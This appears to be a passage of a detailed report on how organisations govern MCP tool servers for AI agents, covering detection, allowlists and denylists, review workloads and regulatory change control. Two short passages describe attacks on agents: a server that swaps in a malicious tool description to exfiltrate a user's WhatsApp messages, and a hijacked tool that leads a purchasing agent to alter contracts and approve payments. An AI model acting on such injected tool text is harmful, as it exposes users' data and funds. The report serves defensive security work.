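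A detector needs some evidence of a connection to an AI service, because any program that downloads files and runs commands behaves much like an agent. Two simpler detectors, which looked only for a network connection and a shell, each raised false alarms on four of nine ordinary tasks, including a package installation.

Canale and Soulis tested the tool on one laptop, with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads. Three of the workloads were copies of the agents, except that they contacted an ordinary service instead of an AI one. The researchers repeated the tests five times with a normal user's rights and five times with an administrator's.

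| Test | Normal user | Administrator |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Agents detected in most runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| False alarms on harmless workloads | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The tool also found a stand-alone MCP server in every run. The test conditions for these results were nearly ideal. The agents kept sending requests, and each test included three scans within about half a minute of the start, whereas the tool is designed to scan once an hour. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the tool after earlier versions failed some of the same tests. It raised no false alarms on the nine workloads, but nine are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if they were a random sample of office work, that result would be consistent with a true rate as high as one in three.

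A longer test better reflected ordinary use. The researchers ran an agent that closed its connection between requests, and they scanned it 40 times at random moments. The tool found it in 15 scans, or 38%. If each hourly scan had the same independent chance of finding such an agent, scans over five hours of continuous work would detect it about 90% of the time.

That agent used Anthropic's service, which has its own range of network addresses. Many AI services share addresses with unrelated websites, and with those services the tool could recognise a connection only for the first few minutes. The tool also had to catch a shell running at the same moment, which happened in only 4 of the 40 scans. At that rate, it would detect the agent during five hours of work about 40% of the time at best.

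The tool missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary, and one inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop. It reads server lists only from the user's profile, so it also misses servers listed in a project's repository unless they are running during a scan. No field trial has yet tested the tool on a company's machines, so its results don't show how many employees use unapproved agents.

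### Does a strict list push people to other clients?

A common objection to strict lists is that people will move to clients that don't have them. Canale and Soulis use this argument to explain why their tool doesn't block anything. They write that an organisation which blocks what it can't see pushes people towards personal devices and web interfaces, and loses the partial view it had. This is their opinion, and they offer no data for it.

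Surveys show that people often break workplace rules on AI. In a 2025 study of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. But the figures cover AI use in general, not tool servers, and don't compare strict employers with lenient ones. People may have broken those rules because they were strict, because they didn't know about them, or because nobody enforced them.

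Canale and Soulis also cite a 2026 model of how organisations govern employees' own AI tools, in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline approach. That result depends on the model's assumptions about how people behave, so it can't confirm those assumptions.

The objection is still plausible, because switching is easy for the 43% of developers in Snyk's data who already have a second AI coding environment. But Canale and Soulis believe that most people who use unapproved agents mean well and often don't know that a policy exists. These people may ask for approval after seeing a clear refusal.

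The earlier illustrative estimate, in which the denylist let through 1.2 of 2.4 malicious installations a year and the allowlist 0.48, gives a sense of how many people would have to switch. Suppose that a share *f* of all installations moves to clients with no list because of the allowlist, that nothing blocks malicious servers there, and that nobody moves under the denylist. The expected number of harmful installations a year under the allowlist is then:

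0.48 × (1 − *f*) + 2.4 × *f*

If 10% of installations moved, the allowlist would let through about 0.67 a year, well below the denylist's 1.2. It would lose its advantage only if more than about 37.5% moved, or 25% if reviewers missed a third of malicious servers instead of a fifth.

However, the people most eager to try new servers are probably the most likely to switch. They install more servers than their colleagues, so a small group could account for a large share of installations. The security team would also lose its record of what they run, which would make any incident harder to investigate.

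## How much work does each list take to maintain?

An allowlist takes much more work than a denylist, because somebody has to examine each server before staff can use it and again when it changes. A denylist needs attention only when an administrator hears of a harmful server, partly because most organisations never try to make the list complete.

### The tasks

Work on an allowlist starts when someone asks for a server and explains what it is for. If no approved server does the same job, a reviewer examines the new one. Cline advises administrators to read the source code, work out what data and permissions the server uses, and check that somebody still maintains it. It also suggests checking the server's data handling against the organisation's rules and trying it in a sandbox. The administrator then writes an entry for every client that staff use, so a company with three coding agents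 may need three entries for one server.

After each update, reviewers have to decide whether the approval still holds. Kraishan recommends that the official registry keep versions of each server's tools so that clients can show users what changed. Until it does, reviewers need a saved copy of the tools to compare with each new release.

Some teams will need a server that fails review, or need one before its review is finished. *Building a Healthy Fleet* (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018), an account of how Google secures its staff's computers, recommends giving every exception a time limit and redesigning the control if a team keeps renewing an exception.

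Removing old entries is the easiest task to neglect, since nobody complains about an entry that is no longer needed. It is also risky in Cline, which treats an empty list of local servers as no restriction, so deleting the last entry lets every local server run. This does not happen in Claude Code.

To maintain a denylist, someone has to follow threat reports, decide which ones could affect staff, and block every form a harmful server might take. Suppose three releases of an npm package are harmful. A user's start command might name any of the three, ask for the latest release or name no version, and it might include `-y`, the longer `--yes` or neither. That makes 15 commands, and Claude Code matches commands exactly, so the denylist needs an entry for each. A user who starts the package with another runner still gets past the list.

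Denylist updates are also urgent. A reviewer can wait a week to check a new server for the allowlist, but a denylist entry for a server that is stealing passwords has to go out to every client the same day.

| Task | List | What makes the work grow |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Handling requests and reviewing new servers | Allowlist | The number of new servers that staff ask for |
| Reviewing updates | Allowlist | The number of approved servers and how often their suppliers change them |
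| Handling exceptions | Allowlist | The number of teams with unusual needs |
| Removing old entries | Mainly allowlist | The length of the list |
| Following threat reports | Denylist | The number of harmful servers in the public supply |
| Covering variants | Denylist | How often attackers republish a server, and how many ways a user can start it |
| Urgent updates | Denylist | The number of attacks and of client products in use |

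The work of maintaining an allowlist therefore grows mainly with the organisation's own use of servers, while the work of maintaining a denylist grows mainly with the number of servers publicly available. King and colleagues prefer allowlists for this reason. They argue that an organisation can define the applications it needs, while the software it might have to block is "infinite".

Allowlist work also depends partly on the public supply of servers, because staff ask for more servers when more are available. A denylist gets long only if somebody tries to make it complete. The official registry grows by about 70 servers a day, so reviewing each new one for three hours would take 6,300 hours a month, or about 40 full-time staff. Organisations with a denylist wait for other people's reports instead, which keeps the work small but lets through harmful servers that nobody has reported yet, as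 happened with `postmark-mcp`.

### An assumed workload

The following example gives the firm from the earlier harm estimate a monthly workload. Every figure in it is an assumption.

| Work | Volume a month | Hours each | Hours a month |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Reviewing new servers | 30 requests | 3 | 90 |
| Reviewing updates | 60 approved servers, one update each | 0.5 | 30 |
| **Allowlist total** | | | **120** |
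| **Denylist total** | Threat reports, variants and urgent entries | | **About 10** |

If one person works 150 hours a month, the allowlist takes up four-fifths of their time and the denylist about a day and a half a month. The allowlist therefore takes 110 more hours a month, or 1,320 a year. In the harm estimate, it prevented 0.72 harmful installations a year that the denylist would have let through, so preventing each one takes about 1,800 extra hours, or a year of one person's work.

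Review time affects the total most. The total falls to 60 hours if a review takes one hour instead of three, and rises to 210 if it takes six. The three-hour and half-hour figures are guesses, and neither the company accounts nor the interview study described below measured them.

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that developers had updated 40.9% of servers in the previous 90 days and had left 21.9% untouched for more than a year. If every server had one update a month, nearly all of them would have changed within 90 days, so the assumption is too high for servers in general. Staff probably ask for the more active ones, though. The npm servers that Liu, Hu and colleagues followed averaged 18 releases each, and MCP was only about 20 months old when their study appeared. One release a month therefore looks reasonable for packaged local servers, although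 a few very active projects could have raised the average.

The example also covers only one month, and the list may not stay at 60 servers. If reviewers approve 20 of the 30 requests each month and nobody removes anything, the firm will have 300 approved servers after a year. Reviewing their updates would take 150 hours a month, more than reviewing new requests. The firm can limit this work only by removing servers almost as fast as it approves them, or by turning down requests that an approved server already covers.

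### Shortcuts

An organisation can cut these hours by approving servers in groups. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), NIST's guidance on permitting only approved programs on company computers, explains that a list can identify programs by publisher instead of by file. The list then needs changing only when the organisation accepts a new publisher or a publisher changes its signing key. But the organisation loses control over which of the publisher's programs run, and old versions with known faults keep running.

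Organisations can also name "trusted updaters", such as patch-management software, whose files go onto the list automatically. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises any trusted publisher or updater may get past the whole list. But if the organisation trusts too few, its own updates stop working.

Claude Code and GitHub Copilot have no rule that matches servers by publisher, but an administrator can approximate one. A wildcard such as `https://*.example.com/*` approves every remote server on a supplier's domain, including any the supplier adds later. For local servers, a reviewer can approve a start command with no version number after checking only who publishes the package. The list then allows updates, including harmful ones, without review.

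A wildcard is safest on a domain the company controls, where the only loss is the separate review of each internal server. Any colleague who can publish on that domain can then offer staff an unreviewed server. On a hosting company's domain, where any customer can get a subdomain, a wildcard would also approve strangers' servers.

A company can also run shared servers centrally. For example, it can run one database server for 20 people and approve its address, instead of having each person start their own copy. The company then has one copy to update, and less outside code runs on laptops, but a mistake in that copy affects all 20 people at once.

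To see how much each shortcut could save the firm, suppose that its 30 monthly requests include 6 for its own internal servers, 10 for servers from established suppliers and 14 for servers from publishers it doesn't know. Its 60 approved servers include 12 internal ones, 28 from established suppliers and 20 from unknown publishers. Checking a supplier's identity takes half an hour. Shared servers meet 6 of the 14 requests for unknown publishers' servers, and each reply takes half an hour. They also replace 10 of the 20 approved servers from unknown publishers, and running them takes 10 hours a month. The firm applies the shortcuts one after another.

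| Shortcut | Hours saved | Hours left | Protection given up |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| None | | 120 | |
| Wildcard for the firm's own domain | 24 | 96 | Review of each internal server |
| Identity check only for established suppliers, with no review of updates | 39 | 57 | Protection from a supplier's harmful or faulty release |
| Shared servers for common jobs | 10 | 47 | Containment, since one fault reaches every user |

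Even with all three shortcuts, the allowlist takes nearly five times as long to maintain as the denylist. Trusting suppliers saves the most time, but it removes the check on updates for nearly half of the approved servers. The firm could keep some of that check by reviewing updates only for suppliers whose servers can change records or read confidential data.

Organisations can also rely on someone else's review. Docker (2025), which makes widely used software for running programs in isolated containers, ties each server it builds for its MCP catalogue to one exact version of the source code. It has also added automated audits and trust levels for publishers. A customer could use these checks for the code and spend its own time deciding whether a server should have access to the customer's data, which Docker can't judge.

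### How Cloudflare and Microsoft run approval

Cloudflare's *Scaling MCP adoption* (2026) describes an approval process built around shared servers. Cloudflare, a network and security company, sells the products it uses in this process, and the account promotes them. The company reports that its engineering, sales, marketing and finance staff all use MCP. It decided early on that local servers were a "security liability" because each employee chose which ones to run and how to update them.

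A central team now manages Cloudflare's servers. An employee who wants to give agents access to an internal system first gets approval from the company's AI governance team, then copies a template, writes the tool definitions and deploys the result as a remote server. The template blocks actions that change data unless someone allows them, keeps an audit log, and handles passwords and keys. Cloudflare says setting up a server takes "minutes of scaffolding", which doesn't include getting approval or writing the tools.

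Staff connect their clients to a portal that shows every internal and outside server they may use. Administrators decide which tools each group gets. For instance, the finance group could only read a code repository, while engineers on company laptops could also change it. A client's allowlist might then need only the portal's address, because administrators would make the detailed decisions in the portal. Cloudflare does not report how many servers it runs, how many people review them or how long approval takes.

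Microsoft describes a more detailed review for servers used inside the company. A server's owner declares what it does, what data it touches, how callers sign in and where it runs. Reviewers check that the server matches this declaration, that its software components are listed and current, and that its code contains no passwords. They then connect to it as a client would, save its tool descriptions, test it for prompt injection and confirm that it asks before making destructive changes. Microsoft publishes the server only after security, privacy and responsible-AI reviews are done and someone is on call to deal with faults.

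Three hours would be a short time for all of that. Microsoft shifts part of the work to server developers, who can run a "ten-minute preflight" on their own machines before submitting. It also lets staff reuse approved servers. In its example, a customer-support team picked an approved connection to its case records, without making a new request, and had a first version of an agent working before lunch.

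Every server in Microsoft's catalogue has an owner and an approval record, and a change to its description triggers another review. Microsoft is still working towards automatically detecting unknown servers on staff machines, notifying their likely owners and blocking the servers until they pass review. It also wants to measure changes to servers "in minutes, not days", which suggests that some repeat reviews still take days. Microsoft says reviews have become faster because every server follows the same path, but it gives no figures, and it sells several of the products it describes.

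Uber has a similar design. In an article for AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, two Uber managers describe a gateway and registry with centrally generated servers and separate levels of trust for internal and external servers. All three companies employ many engineers who can build such a platform, but a firm with one part-time administrator would have to buy one or do without.

### Interviews at eight companies

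There is little independent evidence on how companies manage MCP. *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 practitioners from eight internet and finance companies. Each video interview lasted 90 to 120 minutes and covered 31 core questions, and ten people had a second, half-hour interview. Two of the researchers grouped the answers into themes and agreed closely on the grouping.

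The researchers found that registering tools and setting permissions had become standard steps in the companies' work. Interviewees said that adding a tool to an existing MCP system usually required only registration, which they saw as less work than adapting it separately for each model. The interviewees included developers, architects, business analysts and algorithm designers, but nobody whose listed job was security or IT administration. The researchers did not measure how long approval takes or how many requests companies refuse.

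Chen, Sun and colleagues report that only 30% of teams (about six of the 20 interviewees) could set permissions for individual functions, while most distinguished only between administrators and ordinary users. Only 20% of interviewees (about four) had active defences such as prompt injection detection.

The finance companies avoided connections to outside services, and their interviewees reported almost no risk from external attacks. A company that does this has few outside servers to review, but it still has to build and maintain its own. Its staff also lose the live data and outside tools that the internet companies used MCP to reach. One architect said that a server maintained by somebody else takes little work, while one from the company's own team needs more communication and coordination.

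Seventy per cent of interviewees wanted a central place to register tools, to stop teams building the same thing twice. That supports the case for shared servers, though the interviewees were thinking mainly of development effort. All 20 said the biggest obstacle to fixing a fault was finding its cause. The sample was small, and the researchers chose people who already worked with MCP, so the study identifies common problems but can't show how widespread they are.

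### Experience with approved programs

Organisations have used allowlists for ordinary programs for longer than for tool servers. Sedgewick and colleagues advise that an organisation will need dedicated staff to run one, much as it would for antivirus or intrusion-detection software. They strongly recommend allowlists for high-risk computers, but for ordinary office machines they suggest first assessing whether the extra security justifies the disruption. They say allowlists are most practical on centrally managed machines that run much the same programs from day to day, which makes them poorly suited to a developer's laptop with a changing set of tool servers.

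Updates cause much of the work. With a list of hashes, the computer may block a patched program until an administrator adds its new hash. Somebody also has to remove the hashes of old versions, or faulty software stays approved. Sedgewick and colleagues add that a list that needs more upkeep can still be cheaper in the long run if it prevents enough incidents, since incidents also cost money to clean up.

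Google had nearly a quarter of a million computers running four operating systems, according to *Fleet management at scale* (Mackness, 2017). On its Macs, Google uses Santa, an open-source program it developed that can block any unapproved program. In *Peer reviewed 'allow' and 'deny' software installation decisions to enable scalable protection*, Suh and Saltonstall (2021) wrote that having a central team approve software for a company of Google's size would be "near-impossible".

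Google let its staff vote instead, through a system called Upvote:

1. Santa blocks an unknown program, and Upvote shows the user the results of a malware scan.
2. The user can vote to allow the program or flag it as malware.
3. When the votes reach a first threshold, the people who voted can run the program, and nobody else can.
4. When they reach a much higher threshold, everyone can run it.
5. If anyone flags it as malware, voting stops until an administrator has looked at it.

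Administrators can also approve a publisher's signing certificate, so that staff don't have to vote on software from well-known suppliers. The first voting threshold limits the harm from a bad decision to the people who voted for it, which a central allowlist doesn't do.

In *Santa Past, Present, And Future*, a 2024 talk, Markowsky and White reported that most of Google's computers ran Santa in deny-by-default mode. Both had led work on Santa at Google before moving to North Pole Security, which develops the program. They called maintaining allowlists by hand "not feasible at scale". Santa also lets an administrator approve everything from one supplier but block one of its products, much as a denylist entry can make an exception to a wildcard for tool servers.

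Google's experience shows that a very large company can deny unknown programs by default, but Google gave up central review to do so. It also made an exception for software developers, who can ask through Upvote to leave the strict mode, after which their computers block only programs on the denylist. Suh and Saltonstall recommend granting this exception sparingly. Developers are also heavy users of tool servers, so a firm that copied the exception would have only a denylist on the computers that most need protection.

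Voting might work for tool servers too, but voters would have less evidence to judge them by. A malware scan can recognise a known harmful file, but it can't predict what a remote server will do next month or what text it will return to an agent.

### The cost to users

The assumed workload counts only reviewers' hours, but an allowlist also takes users' time. Exact command matching can block an approved server over one extra argument. It is especially inconvenient with pinned versions, because each new release needs a new command in both the allowlist and each user's configuration. If an administrator replaces the old entry immediately, users who haven't updated their configurations lose access, so it helps to keep both entries for a few days unless the old version is dangerous.

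The company can avoid mismatches by supplying the configuration itself. In Claude Code, servers that an administrator provides through `managedMcpServers` need no allowlist entry. When the administrator adds, changes or removes one, running interactive sessions pick up the change without a restart. The setting accepts only remote servers, so the administrator would have to deploy local ones in the managed file.

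Users lose more time when a server disappears without notice than when they see an error message. Claude Code names the policy when a user tries to reconnect a server that became blocked during a session, but not when the server was already blocked at startup. The practitioners Chen, Sun and colleagues interviewed already struggled to locate faults, and a silent block gives them one more cause to rule out. Anthropic advises administrators to tell affected users which servers a new restriction blocks, a message that takes a few minutes to write.

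Delay is probably the largest burden. Santa originally received new rules at intervals of up to ten minutes, and Google changed it so that people could run a program within seconds of the deciding vote. Approving a tool server that needs a three-hour review will take much longer, especially if the reviewer has other requests waiting.

Suppose each of the firm's 30 monthly requests waits five working days, and the person who made it loses half an hour a day by doing the job another way. Staff then lose 75 hours a month, in addition to the 120 hours reviewers spend. Cutting the wait to one day would reduce the staff's loss to 15 hours, saving 60 hours, or half the reviewers' workload. A firm could shorten the wait without reviewing less carefully, for example by handling requests daily instead of at a weekly meeting.

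## What does change control require in regulated organisations?

Banks, drug manufacturers, government agencies and defence contractors must follow rules about changing their computer systems. These rules generally require change control, under which the organisation assesses, approves and records each requested change and can reverse it. Giving agents a new tool server and editing the list that permits it both count as changes. An allowlist fits this procedure well because someone has to approve each server before staff can use it. A denylist lets staff add unlisted servers without approval, so the organisation needs another way to meet the rules.

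### One server's record

Suppose an insurer's claims team wants Claude Code to answer questions from a reporting database. An analyst finds a suitable local server, an invented package called `@example/report-db`, and asks for version 2.1.0. The record might look like this:

| Step | Date | What the record contains |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Request | 2 March | The analyst names the server, its version, the team that will use it and the database it will read. No approved server does the same job. |
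| Risk assessment | 4 March | A security reviewer notes that the server runs with the user's own permissions and that one of its five tools changes records. The reviewer asks for a read-only database account and a rule that denies that tool. |
| Way back | 4 March | To withdraw the server, an administrator will remove its entry and the database team will close its account. |
| Test | 6 March | A tester runs the server on a separate machine with made-up claims, saves its tool list and confirms that the account can't change records. |
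| Approval | 9 March | The database's owner, who neither requested nor tested the server, approves it for one year. |
| List entry | 10 March | An administrator adds the start command, including the version number, to the allowlist and confirms that the server loads on a managed machine. |

An allowlist entry contains only a matching rule, so the insurer has to keep this record somewhere else, such as the ticketing system it uses for other changes. If it stores its settings file in a code repository, as GitHub allows for Copilot, the repository's history also shows who changed each line and when.

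The steps follow CM-3, the US federal control on configuration change control. Revision 4 of NIST's catalogue of security controls, published in 2013, requires an agency to review each proposed change and consider its effect on security before approving or rejecting it. The agency then documents the decision, makes any approved change, keeps the record for a period it has chosen, and audits the process. For all but the least sensitive systems, it must also test changes before they go live.

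CM-3 doesn't require the approver and the requester to be different people, but a separate control on separation of duties does. A small organisation may not have enough staff to separate these roles, and NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* suggests more frequent auditing, targeted training or stronger personnel screening as substitutes.

Rollback needs more planning than the table shows. Removing the entry stops Claude Code from starting the server, but until somebody closes the database account, a copy in another client could still use it. A publisher can also delete a release from npm, so the insurer should keep its own copy of each version it approves in case it needs to return to one.

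### What a new release triggers

In June the publisher releases version 2.2.0. The insurer's entry names 2.1.0, so nothing changes for staff until somebody opens a second record. The reviewer compares the new tool list with the saved one, checks for other changes and decides whether the March assessment still holds. The tester repeats the test, the database's owner approves the release, and the administrator replaces the entry. The second review takes less time than the first because the purpose, data and users are the same.

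If the entry had not specified a version, staff could have received 2.2.0 without any of these steps, and the March record would describe software that some of them no longer run. NIST counts upgrades as changes, so the insurer would have made an uncontrolled change without anyone editing a file.

The insurer can't hold back a remote server's new release in this way. The NSA warns that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone's approval, so it could later reach sensitive resources without triggering a review.

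The NSA describes a demonstration in which the security company Invariant Labs connected a malicious server to a client that also used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server was designed to give a harmless tool description when the user installed it, then switch to a malicious one after its second use. The new description manipulated the client into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages. A tester who tried the server once would have recorded the harmless description.

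For a remote server, the record therefore has to include how the organisation will handle changes it doesn't control. The organisation could save the tool list and compare it regularly, use a client that blocks changed tools until an administrator accepts them, or require the provider by contract to give notice of changes.

### Routine and emergency changes

Few organisations could put every small update through the full procedure. Under CM-3, the organisation decides which types of change it controls, and NIST notes in the equivalent rules for contractors that not all changes fall under this procedure. An organisation can therefore approve a class of routine changes in advance. It still has to analyse the security impact of changes before making them, so the approval should be based on an analysis of the class and state exactly which changes it includes.

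The insurer might define a routine update as one that meets all of these conditions:

- The release comes from the same publisher and changes only the last part of the version number.
- Its tool list is identical to the saved one.
- It passes the tests from the original record.
- The publisher released it at least 14 days ago.

An administrator can then update the entry and log the change without a new approval. The waiting period matters because the harmful release of `postmark-mcp` would probably have met the first three conditions. Koi publicly reported the problem eight days after that release, within the waiting period. However, useful fixes also wait 14 days unless the insurer treats them as urgent.

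In an emergency, the full review comes after the change. If a threat report names a server that staff use, the administrator on call adds it to the denylist at once, records the reason and time, and has a colleague review the decision the next working day. The insurer needs this record even for a block, because the block may stop the claims team's work and somebody has to decide when to lift it. An urgent security fix for an approved server can go through after a short test, with the rest of the assessment done afterwards.

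Making a change first and getting approval later is harder on the most sensitive federal systems. The high-impact version of CM-3 requires automated mechanisms that prohibit changes until the designated people have approved them, and it has no exception for emergencies. An agency with such a system needs an approver it can reach at any hour, or an emergency procedure that its approvers have authorised in advance.

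### US federal systems

US federal agencies rate the harm that would follow if a system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. A system is low-impact if all three ratings are low, high-impact if any is high, and moderate-impact otherwise. For each level, NIST publishes a baseline set of controls that agencies start from. National security systems follow separate rules.

CM-7(4), the denylist control, and CM-7(5), the allowlist control, both predate MCP, but the baselines that include them have changed. In Revision 4, the moderate baseline contained the denylist control and the high baseline contained the allowlist control. An agency with a moderate-impact system could choose an allowlist instead, but didn't have to. In Revision 5, the moderate and high baselines both contain the allowlist control, and no baseline contains the denylist control.

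A denylist that satisfied the moderate baseline under Revision 4 therefore no longer does so under Revision 5. Low-impact systems have never needed either list, but Revision 5 extends to them the control that restricts who may change a system. For tool servers, that would include who can edit the settings file.

CM-7(5) applies to every program on the system, so an allowlist in Claude Code meets only part of the requirement. The agency would also need application control on the device or something similar. CM-7(5) doesn't specify how precisely to identify a program. The guidance reproduced on myctrl.tools allows an agency to limit authorised software to specific versions or sources, but doesn't require it.

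CM-7(5) fits remote servers poorly, but CM-3 covers changes to an application's configuration settings, which include a client's list of permitted servers. An agency that approves a remote server would therefore probably need a change record for the edit to that list, although neither control mentions tool servers or agents.

#### FedRAMP

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services for federal use, takes the NIST controls and fills in the values that NIST leaves to each organisation. For CM-7(5), at both the moderate and high levels, it requires a review of the authorised software "at least quarterly or when there is a change", according to the copy of the control in Cloudaware's *CM-7(5) Authorized Software*.

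The safer reading of "or" is that a review is due every quarter and also whenever something changes, though a provider could read it as a choice between the two. Under the safer reading, version pinning greatly reduces the review work. Suppose a provider has 60 approved servers, each with one release a month. If new releases reach its machines automatically, it has 180 changes to review each quarter. If it pins every server, the software changes only when the provider accepts a release, so it can check all 60 entries in the quarterly review, update many of them at the same time, and handle urgent fixes separately.

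### Defence contractors

Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information for the US government follow a shorter set of requirements, Special Publication 800-171. Like the federal baselines, it has moved towards requiring allowlists. Requirement 3.4.8 in Revision 2, reproduced in Ancitus' *3.4.8 — Whitelist or Blacklist Software*, accepts either a denylist or an allowlist. In Revision 3, NIST replaced it with requirement 03.04.08, which accepts only an allowlist.

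Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171 came out in May 2024, but the defence department still holds its contractors to Revision 2. Smithers' *Whatever Happened to NIST SP 800-171r3* explains that the department issued an order that month keeping contractors on the older version until further notice. The government aimed to publish a rule in July 2026 to adopt Revision 3. It had not done so by autumn, according to Reinhart's *CMMC and NIST Rev 3 What Defense Contractors Should Know*. Reinhart expects a phase-in period when the rule arrives.

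The Department of War has also changed how it checks that contractors meet the requirements, which it does through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. On 13 July 2026 it suspended the programme's second phase, which would have introduced assessments by outside firms. It now enforces Revision 2 through contractors' own assessments and some government-led ones. A task force delivered its recommendations in September, but the department has not published them.

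| Systems | Older rule | Newer rule |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Federal, low impact | Neither list | Neither list |
| Federal, moderate impact | Denylist (Revision 4) | Allowlist (Revision 5) |
| Federal, high impact | Allowlist (Revision 4) | Allowlist (Revision 5) |
| Defence contractors | Either list (Revision 2, still enforced) | Allowlist (Revision 3, not yet enforced) |

A defence contractor can therefore still meet requirement 3.4.8 with a denylist, as long as it documents and enforces the policy. The separate change control requirements apply to either type of list. A contractor that builds its controls around a denylist now will probably have to replace it once the department adopts Revision 3.

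### Finance and medicines in the EU

The European Union's rules for banks and drug manufacturers cover change in general terms and don't mention tool servers, AI agents, allowlists or denylists. Applying them to tool servers therefore requires interpretation.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. Article 9 requires them to have documented procedures for changes to software, hardware, systems and security parameters, so that they record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change in a controlled way. A local tool server is software, and a list of permitted servers is arguably a security parameter. On that reading, a bank must record each new server and each edit to its list.

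A regulation that supplements DORA requires the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request it and those who carry it out. The firm must decide in advance how it will abandon or reverse a change that goes wrong, and it must assess and approve emergency changes after making them. The insurer's record above would fit these provisions fairly well. If an outside company runs a remote server, the firm may also have to treat that company as a technology supplier and list it in the supplier register that DORA requires.

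Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice covers computerised systems used to make and test medicines. The 2011 version requires manufacturers to control changes to these systems, including configuration changes, by following a defined procedure. The European Commission consulted on a much longer replacement in 2025, so manufacturers should check which version applies to them.

Whether Annex 11 applies to a tool server depends on what the server connects to. If an agent can read or change batch records through the server, the server arguably becomes part of the regulated system, and a new release would need to go through the manufacturer's change procedure. The annex probably would not cover a developer who uses the same server to work on the company's public website. A manufacturer may therefore need two policies for one client, or separate machines for regulated work.

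### The 2026 guidance

Two pieces of non-binding government guidance from 2026 deal directly with agents. One is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The other is the NSA's May paper on MCP.

The joint guidance recommends restricting agents to an "approved allow list of tools and versions that are regularly verified as secure". This is part of its advice on third-party components, which is mainly for people who develop and sell agents, although organisations that use agents may refer to it too. The guidance also recommends keeping a trusted registry of these components.

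In a separate part of the guidance, on setting up agents, the agencies recommend "guardrails and hard constraints, such as deny lists and API-level safety policies", along with explicit rules about what an agent must not do. They don't specify whether the deny lists should contain servers, tools or actions. They also don't present a deny list as an alternative to the approved list, so the guidance supports using both.

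The agencies warn that an incomplete or outdated allowlist may give agents access to resources or commands they shouldn't have. They advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks instead of creating a separate discipline, which supports using ordinary change control for tool servers. Their advice on versioning and rollback is about returning a whole system to known-good behaviour, and an organisation could include its tool servers in that.

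The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many of the uses in this section. An insurer that connects an agent to its claims database, even with read-only access, goes beyond this advice and should be able to explain why.

The NSA mainly recommends keeping an inventory of every MCP agent and tool, with versions, patch history and known security problems, so that staff can react quickly when somebody reports a flaw. Organisations that audit code should apply their strictest level of review to MCP servers. The NSA also points out that developers have stopped maintaining many popular servers, which is a good reason to check that a server is still maintained each time its approval comes up for renewal.

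The NSA also advises organisations to scan their networks for insecure or unauthorised servers, including any "installed or running outside approved change control". It names MCP Scanner, Ramparts, CyberMCP and Proximity as tools that can help. Because servers may change ports, it recommends repeating the scans and comparing the results. A network scan would miss ordinary local servers, so finding those requires an inventory of the machines themselves.

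### Can a denylist meet these requirements?

A denylist records only refusals. If an auditor finds five tool servers on a randomly chosen laptop and none of them is on the denylist, the organisation can show only that nobody had blocked them. It has no record of who approved them, when, or after what assessment, because nobody assessed or approved them. CM-3 requires a review before the change, and documenting the servers afterwards doesn't meet that requirement.

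An organisation could keep its denylist and require staff to request each new server. This creates a proper record when staff follow the rule, but the client will still run unrequested servers that are not on the denylist. An allowlist can leave a similar gap, because an auditor may find no record of anyone assessing a server that was approved only by a wildcard.

People who favour denylists reply that an organisation can compensate with other controls. It can keep an inventory of the servers on each machine, log what agents do with them, and isolate them to limit the damage if one is harmful. Staff can then try new servers without waiting, and the security team can concentrate on the ones people use.

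Logs are probably the weakest of the three. In a fictional scenario from the joint guidance, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access and checks its permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, changes contracts and approves payments. These actions happen under the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look normal and the attack takes longer to discover. An inventory is more useful, but it also finds a server only after somebody has installed it. Only isolation limits harm from a server nobody has examined.

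NIST accepts substitutes, called compensating controls, when a baseline control is technically infeasible, isn't cost-effective or would harm the organisation's work. The substitutes must provide equivalent or comparable protection. The organisation must choose them from NIST's catalogue where possible, explain how they provide that protection and why it couldn't use the original control, and assess and accept the remaining risk. The responsible officials then approve the decision as part of the system's security plan. NIST doesn't allow organisations to use compensating controls to avoid complying with a requirement.

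An agency that wants to use a denylist on a moderate-impact system could try to meet these conditions, perhaps by arguing that reviewing every server costs too much. But the moderate baseline already requires an inventory and automated detection of unauthorised components, so offering only those in place of an allowlist adds no protection. The agency would have to go beyond the baseline, for example with much more frequent detection.

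Isolation is a better candidate. NIST's catalogue includes a control for running software in confined environments with limited privileges. None of the baselines requires it, so using it would add to what agencies must already do. An agency could let developers try unreviewed servers in a virtual machine with no access to sensitive data or the main network, and keep an allowlist everywhere else. It would then need to justify the exception only for those machines.

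The case for compensating controls is weaker in the EU. DORA allows firms to scale their measures to their size and risks, but it requires them to approve every change. A bank could isolate a new server to reduce its risk, and perhaps to justify a quicker assessment. A log of servers that staff had already connected would probably not count as approval.

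## How do organisations move from a denylist to an allowlist?

Organisations often start with a denylist because staff were using tool servers before anyone wrote a policy. Without an inventory of those servers, an administrator can't write an allowlist that includes everything people rely on. Enforcing an incomplete allowlist would stop the missing servers from loading, and people would lose tools they use every day. Claude Code shows no explanation when this happens. A denylist can take effect on the first day because it affects only people who use a server on it.

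An organisation can then move to an allowlist in stages. The conditions below are suggestions, and each organisation has to set its own thresholds.

| Stage | Move on when |
| :--- | :--- |
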